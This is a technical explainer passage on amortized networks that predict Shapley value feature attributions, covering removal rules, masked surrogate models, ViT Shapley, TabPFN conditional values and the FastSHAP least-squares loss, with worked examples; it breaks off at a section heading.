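# Amortized explainer networks that predict Shapley values in one forward pass

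## Shapley values, their cost, and the idea of training a network to predict them

A feature attribution assigns each input feature of a machine-learning model a number for how much it contributed to a particular prediction. Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members, are among the most popular feature attributions. They are slow to compute, because a good estimate for a single prediction can take thousands of runs of the model. An amortized explainer is a separate neural network trained to output the Shapley values directly. Once trained, it needs only one forward pass, a single run from input to output, for each new explanation.

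*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates attribution with a passenger on the Titanic. A simple classifier predicts a 67% chance that she survives, compared with 32% for passengers in general. The attribution gives a large positive value to her being female, a negative value to her travelling third class and a small negative value to her being an adult.

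### Dividing a prediction among its features

Computing Shapley values requires knowing what the model would predict with some features missing. The value function $v(S)$ gives that prediction, usually the probability or log-odds of one class, when only the features in the subset $S$ are present. Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so $v$ needs a rule for handling them. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, survey the rules in use, which range from plugging in a fixed baseline value to fitting a separate model that accepts partial inputs. Changing the rule changes $v$ and therefore the attributions.

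Take $v$ as settled for now, and suppose a classifier with three features gives these probabilities for one input:

| Features present | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The full prediction is 0.8 and the prediction with no features is 0.2, which leaves 0.6 to divide. Feature 1 adds 0.3 when it arrives first, but 0.5 when feature 2 is already there. The Shapley value averages such marginal contributions over every subset $S$ of the other features. With $D$ for the full set of $d$ features, it is

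$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The weight in front is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$. With three features, it equals 1/3 for the empty subset, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. The Shapley value of feature 1 is therefore (1/3)(0.3) + (1/6)(0.5) + (1/6)(0.3) + (1/3)(0.5) = 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.2 for feature 2 and 0 for feature 3.

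Feature 1 alone raises the prediction by 0.3 and feature 2 alone raises it by 0.1, but together they raise it by 0.6. The extra 0.2 comes from their interaction, and each feature's Shapley value includes half of it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove that Shapley values split every interaction equally among the features that take part in it.

Four properties pin the formula down, and no other rule has all of them:

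- Efficiency: the attributions sum to the full prediction minus the prediction with no features. Here 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.8 − 0.2.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset receive the same value.
- The null-feature property, which game theorists usually call the dummy axiom: a feature that never changes $v$ receives zero, as feature 3 does.
- Additivity: if $v$ is the sum of two value functions, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. One can explain the trees of an ensemble separately and add up the results.

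All four properties describe the game $v$. A feature that the target model (the model being explained) does not use can still receive credit if the rule for missing features lets it carry information about neighbouring features. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing the game with the model on this point.

### What exact values cost, and two ways of sampling

The formula requires $v$ for every subset of the features, and $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. The game above therefore takes 8 model evaluations, each a run of the model on one masked input. A census data set with 12 features takes 4,096, a bank-marketing data set with 17 takes 131,072, and a bankruptcy data set with 96 takes about $8 \times 10^{28}$. These evaluations usually take up most of the computing time, rather than the arithmetic that follows them, according to *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score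 Sampling* (2024). Some removal rules multiply the number of evaluations further, because they average each $v(S)$ over many replacement values for the missing features.

Computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard in general, so no fast exact method works for every model. Linear models and decision trees are exceptions: both have fast exact algorithms when missing features are filled in from a fixed set of background examples, so an explainer network has little to offer there. For deep networks, people estimate Shapley values by sampling.

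Permutation sampling draws a random ordering of the features, starts from the empty subset and adds the features one at a time, recording how much $v$ changes at each step. It then averages each feature's changes over many orderings. In the three-feature game, the ordering 1, 2, 3 takes $v$ from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.8, which gives (0.3, 0.3, 0). The reverse ordering gives (0.5, 0.1, 0), and the average of the two is exactly the Shapley values, (0.4, 0.2, 0). *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that one ordering plus its reverse is enough whenever features interact at most in pairs, though this is rarely true of real models. With $m$ orderings of $d$ features, the method takes $md + 1$ model evaluations, according to *Selective Explanations* (2024). Its estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average, but their error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who sampled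 separately for each feature, calculated that keeping 99% of estimates within 0.01 of the true value could take about 65,000 samples per feature in the worst case, with two model runs per sample. In their experiments, about a thousand samples per feature already gave a reasonably low error, but explaining one prediction of a boosted classifier with 279 features still took more than an hour on a laptop of the time.

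KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced along with the name SHAP, samples subsets instead of orderings. It draws them from the Shapley kernel, a distribution that gives a subset $S$ a probability proportional to

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

and leaves out the empty and full subsets, whose values it uses as constraints. The method evaluates $v$ on each subset drawn and fits a linear model that predicts $v(S)$ from which features are present, forcing the coefficients to satisfy efficiency. The coefficients are the estimates, because the Shapley values solve this regression exactly when it covers all subsets. The kernel favours very small and very large subsets: with ten features, a given single-feature subset is 70 times as likely to come up as a given subset of five. A common refinement, paired sampling,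 evaluates the complement of every subset it draws, and it improves the estimates substantially.

Which sampler converges faster depends on the problem. Chen and colleagues found that KernelSHAP with paired sampling did best on data sets with 10 and 79 features. On a data set with 280 features, methods that spend more samples on the features with noisier contributions did better. With all of these methods, the estimates differ from run to run, and the computation starts over for every new input, even one almost identical to the last.

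### Amortization and the three models involved

Amortization means doing a large computation once so that each later one is fast. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem of computing a quantity $a(b)$ for many different inputs $b$ when each computation is slow. One can run the computation separately for each input, or train a network to approximate $a(b)$ and use its predictions. Here $b$ is an input to the target model and $a(b)$ is its vector of Shapley values. Training such a network may work because similar inputs often have similar attributions, and a pretrained network already extracts features relevant to the task. It saves compute only if one needs enough explanations to offset the initial training.

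Three models take part in the usual arrangement. The last column of the table shows ideal outputs for the three-feature game.

| Model | What goes in | What comes out | In the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | the complete input | the prediction to explain | 0.8 |
| Surrogate model | the input with some features masked | an estimate of the target model's prediction from the visible features | 0.5 with features 1 and 3 visible |
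| Explainer network | the complete input | one estimated Shapley value per feature | 0.4, 0.2, 0 |

The surrogate model supplies $v$. It learns to reproduce the target model's predictions from partial inputs and is used mainly during the explainer network's training. Afterwards, the explainer network can run alone on new inputs. For a classifier with several classes, it typically returns a separate set of attributions for each class. Neither the target model nor the surrogate has to be a neural network; both can be tree ensembles.

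This arrangement has two weaknesses that sampling from the target model does not. First, the surrogate model's errors can add to the explainer network's. Even an explainer network that matches the surrogate model's Shapley values perfectly can still misdescribe the target model if the surrogate is a poor copy. Second, a user who distrusts a KernelSHAP estimate can improve it by drawing more subsets, but rerunning a trained explainer network returns the same numbers. Those numbers also may not satisfy efficiency. For the game above, a network might output 0.35, 0.2 and 0.02, which sum to 0.57 when efficiency requires 0.6.

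### Earlier learned explainers, and the problem of labels

Learned explainers existed before they were used to predict Shapley values. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) trained a network, L2X, to select the $k$ features of an input that are most informative about the target model's output. During training, one network gives every feature a weight and samples features according to those weights. A second network, trained jointly with the first, learns to reproduce the target model's prediction from the sampled features, with the rest set to zero. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) later pointed out that this second network is in effect a surrogate model. At explanation time, L2X needs one forward pass, while KernelSHAP needs thousands of evaluations of the target model. However, L2X's weights only rank the features and do not divide the prediction among them, so they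 cannot replace Shapley values.

*CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) came closer to ordinary supervised learning. It first made a label for every training input by running the target model on the whole input and then once more with each feature masked in turn. The label recorded how much masking each feature raised the model's loss (its error against the true answer), rescaled to sum to one. A separate network then learned to predict these labels. For $N$ inputs with $p$ features, making the labels takes $N(p+1)$ runs of the target model, which is little compute, and Schwab and Karlen reduced $p$ for large images by masking blocks of pixels. In a test on 100 photographs of gorillas and zebras, they masked the 30% of pixels that each method ranked highest. Masking CXPlain's choices changed the classifier's confidence more than masking those of LIME, an older method that fits a small linear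 model around each input. They also remarked that the one-off compute for training "typically amortises quickly".

The labels take little compute because they ignore most subsets. Removing one feature at a time from the full input of the three-feature game lowers the prediction by 0.5, 0.3 and 0. These drops sum to 0.8 instead of the 0.6 to be divided, because they count the interaction between features 1 and 2 twice. The error is worse when features are redundant. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example, a model computes "1 OR 1". Masking either input alone leaves the output at 1, so one-at-a-time masking credits neither, while the Shapley value gives them equal positive shares. CXPlain measures loss instead of the prediction, but it also masks one feature at a time, so it too can fail to credit redundant features.

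CXPlain's training method could in principle use Shapley values as labels, but computing them takes many model evaluations. Exact labels for 10,000 training inputs with 17 features would take 1.3 billion evaluations, which is barely feasible for a small tabular model and infeasible for a large image classifier, even with only 17 features. Estimating the labels precisely by sampling also takes many evaluations. Štrumbelj and Kononenko found errors close to zero only above roughly 10,000 samples per feature. At that rate, their procedure would need nearly two million model evaluations to label a single input with 96 features.

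Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, judged it computationally intractable to build a large training set of true Shapley values, so they designed a loss function that needs no labels. Some later work uses approximate labels instead. For text classification, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) computes reference scores with an existing sampling estimator and fits a language model to them. Covert and colleagues accepted even less precision, training on very noisy estimates that take little compute. They argued that errors which average out to zero slow training but don't change what the network eventually learns.

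## Removing features with a masked surrogate model

An explainer network learns the Shapley values of one value function, so someone has to choose how to handle missing features before training. *Explaining by Removing* compares 26 explanation methods that work by removing features and lists 14 ways to remove them, from blurring pixels to training a separate model for every subset of features. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP (a fast method for decision trees) apply the same formula to the same predictions and differ only in how they remove features.

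### Three removal rules

Write $x_S$ for the visible features of an input $x$, $\bar S$ for the hidden ones and $f$ for the target model. Three rules matter most for Shapley values:

- Baseline removal fills the hidden features with fixed values $b$, such as zeros or averages: $v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$.
- Marginal removal fills them with values copied from other examples, whether or not those values fit the visible features, and averages the predictions: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$.
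- Conditional removal averages the target model's predictions over only those examples that match the visible features: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

Marginal and conditional removal agree when the features are independent, but real features rarely are. Suppose a credit model approves everyone with a high income (output 1) and rejects everyone else (output 0). It also receives home ownership as an input but does not use it. Half of all applicants have a high income, half own a home, and 90% of homeowners have a high income. For an applicant with both, and a baseline of low income and no home, the rules give:

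| Rule | $v$(none) | $v$(income) | $v$(home) | $v$(both) | Shapley value of income | Shapley value of home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Under conditional removal, home ownership raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 when it is added first, because most homeowners have a high income. It adds nothing when income is already visible. These two contributions average 0.2, even though the model ignores home ownership.

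### Which rule is right

People who prefer marginal removal regard that 0.2 as a mistake, because the model would still approve the loan if the applicant sold the house. Such a value would mislead a developer who wants to know which inputs the model responds to, or a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change. Conditional values also cannot distinguish a feature from its close substitutes. If homeowners and high earners were exactly the same people, income and home ownership would each receive 0.25, whichever of them the model used.

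Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) see that last property as an advantage in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Two models that use different features but agree on every realistic input make the same decisions about everyone, so they should get the same explanation. Marginal removal can distinguish them only by running them on combinations of features that never occur. The models weren't trained on such inputs, so their outputs may be arbitrary. With handwritten digits, for example, marginal removal splices pixels from one image into another, and the result is not a digit.

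They tested this on an outlier detector, where the correct explanation was known. Each synthetic example had 20 features, all noisy copies of one hidden binary value, except that in the 1% of examples that were outliers, the first five features copied the opposite value. The detector found every outlier. A correct explanation should rank those five features highest, but marginal removal failed to do this for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional removal failed far less often. Splicing broke the correlations between features, so the detector flagged spliced versions of normal data as outliers. This is a hard case for marginal removal because the detector is designed to react to unusual combinations of features. A model whose output changes slowly with its input would probably be affected less.

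In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than \$50,000. They then fine-tuned it, penalizing any change in its output when they switched the person's recorded sex. The fine-tuned network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. Its marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional values barely changed. An auditor who relied on marginal values would conclude that sex no longer mattered, although almost every prediction was the same.

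I think this experiment supports conditional removal less than it first appears to, since the zero is an accurate description of the function.

The network returns the same output whichever sex is entered, and other features now carry the information. A conditional value for sex can also be well above zero for a model that never received sex as an input, if its other inputs correlate with sex. Such a value shows that decisions differ predictably between the sexes, but not how the model produces the difference.

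*Explaining by Removing* also argues that conditional removal is the only rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability. In the credit example, the model approves 90% of homeowners, so the probability of approval given that someone owns a home must be 0.9. The argument succeeds if $v(S)$ is supposed to represent that conditional probability, but marginal removal is better suited to showing what happens when an input changes. The case for conditional removal is stronger for images, because few people want to know how a classifier responds to spliced pixels.

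Software tends to let the user choose. Prior Labs, which develops the pretrained table model TabPFN, supports all three rules in its explanation tools. Explainer networks can also use any of them, and Jethani and colleagues obtained accurate estimates with baseline, marginal and surrogate-based value functions. They made the surrogate the default partly for speed, because it needs only one model evaluation for each $v(S)$.

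### Training the surrogate

Conditional removal is hard to carry out directly because, with continuous features, hardly any two examples share the same visible values, which leaves too few to average over. One solution is to train a separate model for every subset of features. Frye and colleagues did this for a data set with ten features, which required 1,024 random forests. Another is to train a generative model that fills in plausible values for the hidden features. A surrogate model avoids both by learning the average directly for all subsets at once.

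Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw an input $x$ from the training data and run the target model on all of it.
2. Draw a random subset $S$ and replace every feature outside it with a mask value that never occurs in the data, such as −1 for features that are never negative.
3. Run the surrogate model $g$ on the masked input.
4. Adjust the surrogate to bring its prediction closer to the target model's prediction from the complete input.

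For a classifier, the usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they separate. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\sum_y f_y(x)\,\log\frac{f_y(x)}{g_y(x_S;\beta)}\right],$$

where $y$ runs over the classes and $\beta$ stands for the surrogate's parameters. The true labels do not appear, because the surrogate has to copy the target model, including its mistakes.

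It may seem odd to train a model on a target it cannot reach, since $x_S$ does not determine $f(x)$. But this is what makes the surrogate learn an average. Fix a subset and its visible values. Many complete inputs share those values, and the target model gives them different predictions, but the surrogate has to return a single distribution $q$ for all of them. Its expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y f_y(X)\log f_y(X)\,\Big|\,x_S\Big] - \sum_y \mathbb{E}\big[f_y(X)\mid x_S\big]\,\log q_y .$$

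Only the right-hand term depends on $q$. It is the cross-entropy between the average prediction and $q$, and it is smallest when the two are equal. The best possible surrogate therefore returns $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, the value function that conditional removal requires. In the credit example with only home ownership visible, the loss is $-0.9\log q - 0.1\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 0.9$. Frye and colleagues used squared error instead of KL divergence. The optimum is the same because the mean also minimizes expected squared error.

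The proof assumes unlimited data and a surrogate flexible enough to represent every conditional average. It also requires every subset to have some chance of being drawn, however small. In practice the size of that chance matters, because a finite network will be most accurate on the subsets it trains on most. Jethani and colleagues draw subsets from the Shapley kernel because the explainer network's training loss later evaluates the surrogate on subsets from the same distribution. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, draw the subset's size uniformly and then choose its members at random.

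For an image with 196 patches, subsets with between a quarter and three-quarters of the patches visible make up half of the draws when subset sizes are sampled uniformly, but only 19% of draws from the Shapley kernel. Subsets with one patch visible or one patch hidden make up 17% of kernel draws, compared with 1% of uniform draws. A surrogate trained only on kernel draws would also have to extrapolate to the empty and full subsets, whose values the explainer's loss uses. Uniform sizes therefore seem safer when other people may compute Shapley values from the same surrogate by different methods.

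A model trained with random masking from the start needs no surrogate. With the usual cross-entropy loss, it learns to predict the label's probability from whatever features are visible. This is simpler, but it does not help explain a model that already exists.

### Hiding image patches from a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, typically in a 14 × 14 grid, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. In every layer, self-attention updates each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Self-attention offers a cleaner way to remove a patch than painting over it.

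Attention masking sets the scores of the hidden patches to a very large negative number before the softmax, so their weights become zero. If three tokens have equal scores, each gets a weight of 1/3. Masking one before the softmax gives the other two 1/2 each, whereas masking it afterwards leaves them at 1/3, so the weights no longer sum to one and the layer's output shrinks. If every layer applies the mask before the softmax, the prediction is the same as if the model had received only the visible patches. Keeping the hidden tokens in the computation is convenient because images with different numbers of visible patches can then run in the same batch.

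However, a model that can run on 40 patches has not necessarily learned to make sensible predictions from 40 patches. Covert and colleagues, whose method is called ViT Shapley, tested this on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, and photographs of pets in 37 classes. They removed patches at random and measured the KL divergence between each partial prediction and the prediction from the whole image. They compared five methods on the original classifiers:

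- attention masking before the softmax
- attention masking after the softmax
- setting the pixels of the patch to zero
- setting the patch's token to zero
- replacing the patch with a random one from the data set

They also fine-tuned the classifiers with the surrogate loss, once with attention masking and once with zeroed pixels.

With fewer than 25% of patches missing, most methods stayed close to the original predictions. Enough of the object usually remained visible, especially in the ImageNet photographs, where objects are large, and the input still resembled the classifier's training data. With more patches missing, all the methods without fine-tuning diverged from the original predictions. The two fine-tuned versions did best at every level of removal and performed about equally well, so fine-tuning mattered much more than the choice between attention masking and blank pixels.

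The comparison favours the fine-tuned versions somewhat, because their training minimized the same KL divergence that the test measured. But they also stayed more accurate on the true labels, which the training loss did not target directly. The result matters for Shapley values because the formula gives every subset size the same total weight. With 196 patches, three-quarters of the overall weight falls on subsets with more than a quarter of the patches missing. Shapley values computed with the original classifier would therefore depend mostly on its least reliable predictions.

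Computer-vision researchers call the underlying problem missingness bias, meaning that the prediction changes because of how features are removed rather than because of the information lost. A black square, for example, may resemble an object. Attention masking leaves no black square, but an image with most of its tokens absent is still unlike anything in ordinary training data. Frye and colleagues found a similar pattern with handwritten digits. When they replaced the removed pixels with pixels from other images, features made a noticeable difference only in subsets that already contained nearly all the pixels. With a conditional value function, features made a noticeable difference with far fewer pixels visible.

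### Surrogate error and explainer error

Errors in the surrogate add to the explainer network's own, and a simple identity separates the two. Let $v^*$ be the true conditional expectation, $g$ the surrogate's value function and $\hat\phi$ the explainer's output. Then

$$\hat\phi - \phi(v^*) = \underbrace{\hat\phi - \phi(g)}_{\text{explainer error}} + \underbrace{\phi(g) - \phi(v^*)}_{\text{surrogate error}}.$$

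Because Shapley values are additive, the surrogate error equals $\phi(g - v^*)$, the Shapley values of the surrogate's errors on individual subsets. Each attribution is an average of differences between two values of $v$, so if the surrogate is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on every subset, each attribution changes by at most $2\varepsilon$.

Suppose the surrogate for the credit model returns 0.7 instead of 0.9 when only home ownership is visible, and is right everywhere else. Its Shapley values are then 0.4 for income and 0.1 for home ownership, instead of the true conditional values of 0.3 and 0.2. A perfect explainer network would reproduce 0.4 and 0.1. These attributions still sum to 0.5, so checking efficiency would not reveal the problem. Comparing them with reference values sampled from the same surrogate would also miss it, because that comparison measures only the explainer's error.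 Jethani and colleagues scored FastSHAP this way in most of their tests.

Surrogate error is harder to measure because $v^*$ is usually unknown. The training loss does not measure this error, since even a perfect surrogate has a positive loss. In the credit example, the lowest achievable loss with only home ownership visible is about 0.33, all of it due to not knowing the applicant's income. Similarly, the KL scores in the patch-removal experiment rank the removal methods but do not measure how far the best one is from correct.

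Frye and colleagues could measure how far each removal method was from the true conditional expectation on a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features, because enough people gave the same answers to compute the conditional averages directly. The lowest possible squared error was 0.0436. Their surrogate had an error of 0.0441, a generative model 0.0536 and marginal removal 0.0634. The excess over the minimum is the mean squared distance from the true conditional expectation. Its square root gives the typical error in predicted probability, which was about 0.02 for the surrogate, 0.10 for the generative model and 0.14 for marginal removal.

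The surrogate did well on this problem, but the problem was easy. On three other data sets, including handwritten digits, it again had the lowest error of the three methods, though the lowest possible error was unknown. It also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative model to produce equally precise Shapley values. But the same generative model can serve every target model trained on the same data, while a surrogate has to be retrained for each.

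### Conditional Shapley values from a pretrained tabular model

For small tables, a pretrained model can now estimate the conditional expectations without further training. TabPFN is a transformer trained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. It takes a labelled table and some new rows as a single input, and predicts the new labels in one forward pass. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used it to compute $v(S)$ for any target model. For each subset $S$, they gave TabPFN the training table with only the columns in $S$, using the target model's predictions as labels. Its prediction for a new row then estimates $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x_S]$. This avoids fitting a separate neural network to every subset, which had previously taken too long to be practical.

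In a simulation with eight correlated Gaussian features, the true conditional Shapley values were computable, so the error could be measured directly. TabPFN was more accurate than every other regression method, including the trained surrogates. Methods that assumed Gaussian data did better still, but the simulated data was Gaussian. Explaining 250 predictions took 64 seconds with one forward pass per prediction. Averaging eight passes took 210 seconds and did not meaningfully improve accuracy.

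On real data, Olsen and Christensen used Frye and colleagues' squared-error score. Lower scores are better, but the minimum is unknown. The table compares TabPFN, averaged over eight passes, with a random forest surrogate and with marginal removal.

| Data set | Features | Target model | Marginal removal | Random-forest surrogate | TabPFN, one fit per subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 8 | smooth regression | 9.144 | 1.311 | 1.142 |
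| Diabetes | 10 | linear regression | 0.196 | 0.143 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | random forest | 0.145 | 0.085 | 0.129 |

TabPFN beat every trained surrogate on Abalone and Diabetes. On Abalone, it took about 4 minutes, compared with 3 hours 47 minutes for the random-forest surrogate. On Diabetes, it took 14 minutes, compared with 1 hour 34 minutes. Part of this speedup comes from running TabPFN on a GPU and the other methods on a CPU. Ordinary linear regression, fitted separately to each subset, scored 0.126 on Diabetes in two seconds, which makes TabPFN's gain there less impressive.

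TabPFN did badly on Wine. Most versions scored between 0.142 and 0.145 (lower is better), hardly better than ignoring the correlations altogether, while random forests fitted to each subset scored 0.071. Olsen and Christensen nonetheless describe TabPFN as slightly worse than the tree-based methods. The target model for Wine is a random forest, whose predictions change in sudden steps, while TabPFN fits smooth functions best. Olsen and Christensen recommend choosing a regression model that resembles the target model. ViT Shapley's surrogate already does, because it starts as a copy of the classifier.

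They also tried using TabPFN as a single surrogate for all subsets. TabPFN accepts missing values, so they gave it the complete training table and marked the hidden features as missing only in the new rows. On Abalone the error was between about 6 and 7, closer to that of marginal removal than to those of the other methods. They suspect that TabPFN's synthetic training data rarely included entirely missing columns, which would make this failure the same as that of attention masking without fine-tuning. Adding masked rows to the table, with a separate table for each subset size, reduced the error to 1.175. But the run time rose to more than two and a half hours, which removes most of the speed advantage over a trained surrogate.

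Fitting TabPFN to each subset also becomes slow as features are added. A census data set with 14 features has 16,384 feature subsets, and explaining 162 people took about 11 hours with single passes, or roughly four minutes per person. That may be fast enough for checking a trained surrogate on a few inputs, but it is too slow for training an explainer network, which needs $v(S)$ for many subsets of every training input. ViT Shapley, for example, draws 32 subsets per image at each step. A trained surrogate computes each of those values in one forward pass.

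## Training on the least-squares loss: FastSHAP

Jethani and colleagues' FastSHAP trains an explainer network without using Shapley values as labels. The Shapley values are the solution to the regression behind KernelSHAP, so FastSHAP uses the squared error of that regression as its training loss. Estimating this loss takes only a few evaluations of $v$ per input.

### Shapley values as a regression

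Suppose one approximates a game by giving each feature a fixed number $\phi_i$ and adding up the numbers of whichever features are visible. In 1988 Charnes and colleagues proved, as Faigle and Grabisch (2016) recount in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, that the Shapley values are the best such numbers under a particular weighting of the subsets. They minimize

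$$\sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subsetneq D} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i \in D}\phi_i = v(D) - v(\emptyset),$$

where $\mu(S) = (d-1)/\bigl(\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)\bigr)$ is the Shapley kernel, from which KernelSHAP draws its subsets. (Faigle and Grabisch print the weight upside down, which makes no difference with three features but does with four or more.) For the empty and full subsets, the formula divides by zero. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, treat those two weights as infinite. An infinitely weighted error has to be zero, so the fit must match $v$ exactly with no features and with all of them, which is where the efficiency constraint comes from.

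Comparing two features explains the choice of kernel. Minimizing the squared error makes $\phi_i - \phi_j$ equal to a weighted average of $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})$ over all subsets $S$ that contain neither feature. Each term is the change in the prediction from replacing $j$ with $i$ while the other visible features stay the same. The difference between two Shapley values is also an average of this kind, with every size of $S$ counting equally. Since there are $\binom{d-2}{|S|}$ subsets of each size, each subset needs a weight proportional to $1/\binom{d-2}{|S|}$, and the Shapley kernel's weights have this form. The differences determine the values up to a shared constant, which the efficiency constraint fixes.

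In the three-feature game from the first section, showing feature 1 instead of feature 2 raises the prediction by 0.2, whether or not feature 3 is visible. Showing feature 1 instead of feature 3 raises it by 0.3 when feature 2 is hidden and by 0.5 when feature 2 is visible, an average of 0.4. The Shapley values, (0.4, 0.2, 0), are the only attributions that have these differences and sum to 0.6.

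With three features, the kernel gives each of the six subsets a normalized weight of 1/6. The table compares the exact Shapley values with (0.36, 0.16, −0.04), the best fit without the efficiency constraint. Each error is the true change in $v$ minus the fitted change.

| Visible features | $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$ | Fit with Shapley values | Error | Fit without efficiency | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
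| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1, 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 1, 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| 2, 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Mean squared error | | | 0.0067 | | 0.0027 |

The exact Shapley values do not fit perfectly, because no sum of separate contributions can reproduce the interaction between features 1 and 2. Their loss is 0.0067, and a set of wrong values has a lower loss.

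Even with efficiency enforced, measuring the error requires reference Shapley values, because a low loss does not show how large the error is. For example, the attributions (0.40, 0.15, 0.05) are off by 0.05 on two features, and their loss is 0.0083. Judging whether that loss is good requires the minimum for that input, which depends on how strongly its features interact. The loss can still rank two networks on the same validation data, because the minimum is the same for both, and Jethani and colleagues use the validation loss to decide when to stop training.

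### The loss and the training steps

KernelSHAP solves this regression from scratch for every input. FastSHAP puts the explainer network's output in place of the unknown numbers and averages the squared error over the training data:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_{x,y}(S) - v_{x,y}(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

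Here $x$ is a training input, $y$ is a class drawn uniformly, $S$ comes from the Shapley kernel and $\theta$ stands for the explainer network's parameters. The value function $v_{x,y}$ gives the surrogate model's probability for class $y$. In its simplest form, each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw an input $x$, a class $y$ and a subset $S$.
2. Run the explainer network on the complete input to get one attribution per feature.
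3. Optionally, add the same amount to every attribution so that they satisfy efficiency.
4. Run the surrogate model with only the features in $S$ visible, and subtract the prediction with no features.
5. Add up the attributions of the features in $S$ and square the difference from the result of step 4.
6. Change $\theta$ slightly in the direction that reduces this squared error. The surrogate model stays fixed.

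Suppose the network returns (0.35, 0.10, 0) for the three-feature game. Step 3 changes this to (0.40, 0.15, 0.05). If the subset contains only feature 1, the surrogate's prediction rises by 0.3 while the attribution is 0.40, so the squared error is 0.01. The update will lower feature 1's attribution, even though 0.40 is its exact Shapley value. Single updates are often wrong in this way, and training works only because the errors cancel over many subsets.

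*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley benchmarks, uses this loss as an experimental control because the training steps are the same for every removal rule. Software for different kinds of Shapley values often uses different approximations, so it is hard to tell whether two sets of attributions differ because of the definition or the algorithm. Training an explainer network in the same way for each definition removes the difference in algorithm, although some value functions may still be harder for a network to learn than others.

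### Why the best possible network is exact

The loss averages over inputs and classes. A sufficiently flexible network can fit the attributions for each input separately, so it minimizes the average by minimizing every input's term. With efficiency enforced, each term is the constrained regression above, which has a single solution. The network with the lowest possible loss therefore returns the exact Shapley values, even though it is trained without any.

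Jethani and colleagues' proof has several conditions:

- The attributions must satisfy efficiency. Otherwise the minimum for the three-feature game is (0.36, 0.16, −0.04).
- There must be unlimited training inputs. Subsets are in practice inexhaustible, because training draws new ones at every step, but a network can still overfit a small set of inputs. Any unlabelled input from the right distribution will do, since the loss uses only the surrogate's predictions.
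- The network must be able to represent the function from inputs to Shapley values, and training must find the optimum. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, and the Shapley values vary continuously with the input if the surrogate is a continuous neural network. A tree ensemble does not meet this condition, because its predictions jump. In the census and bankruptcy experiments the target models were tree ensembles, but the surrogates were neural networks.

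The result also holds only on the training distribution. Inputs outside it add nothing to the loss, so a network that minimizes the loss could return anything for them. The Shapley values are those of $v$, so they still reflect the surrogate's errors.

In practice, one can enforce efficiency exactly but only approximate the other conditions. The proof shows that FastSHAP's training objective is optimized by the Shapley values. This is not true of every fast attribution method; CXPlain, for example, would not return Shapley values however long it trained. How close a trained FastSHAP network gets to them is an empirical question, covered in a later section.

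### Making the attributions add up

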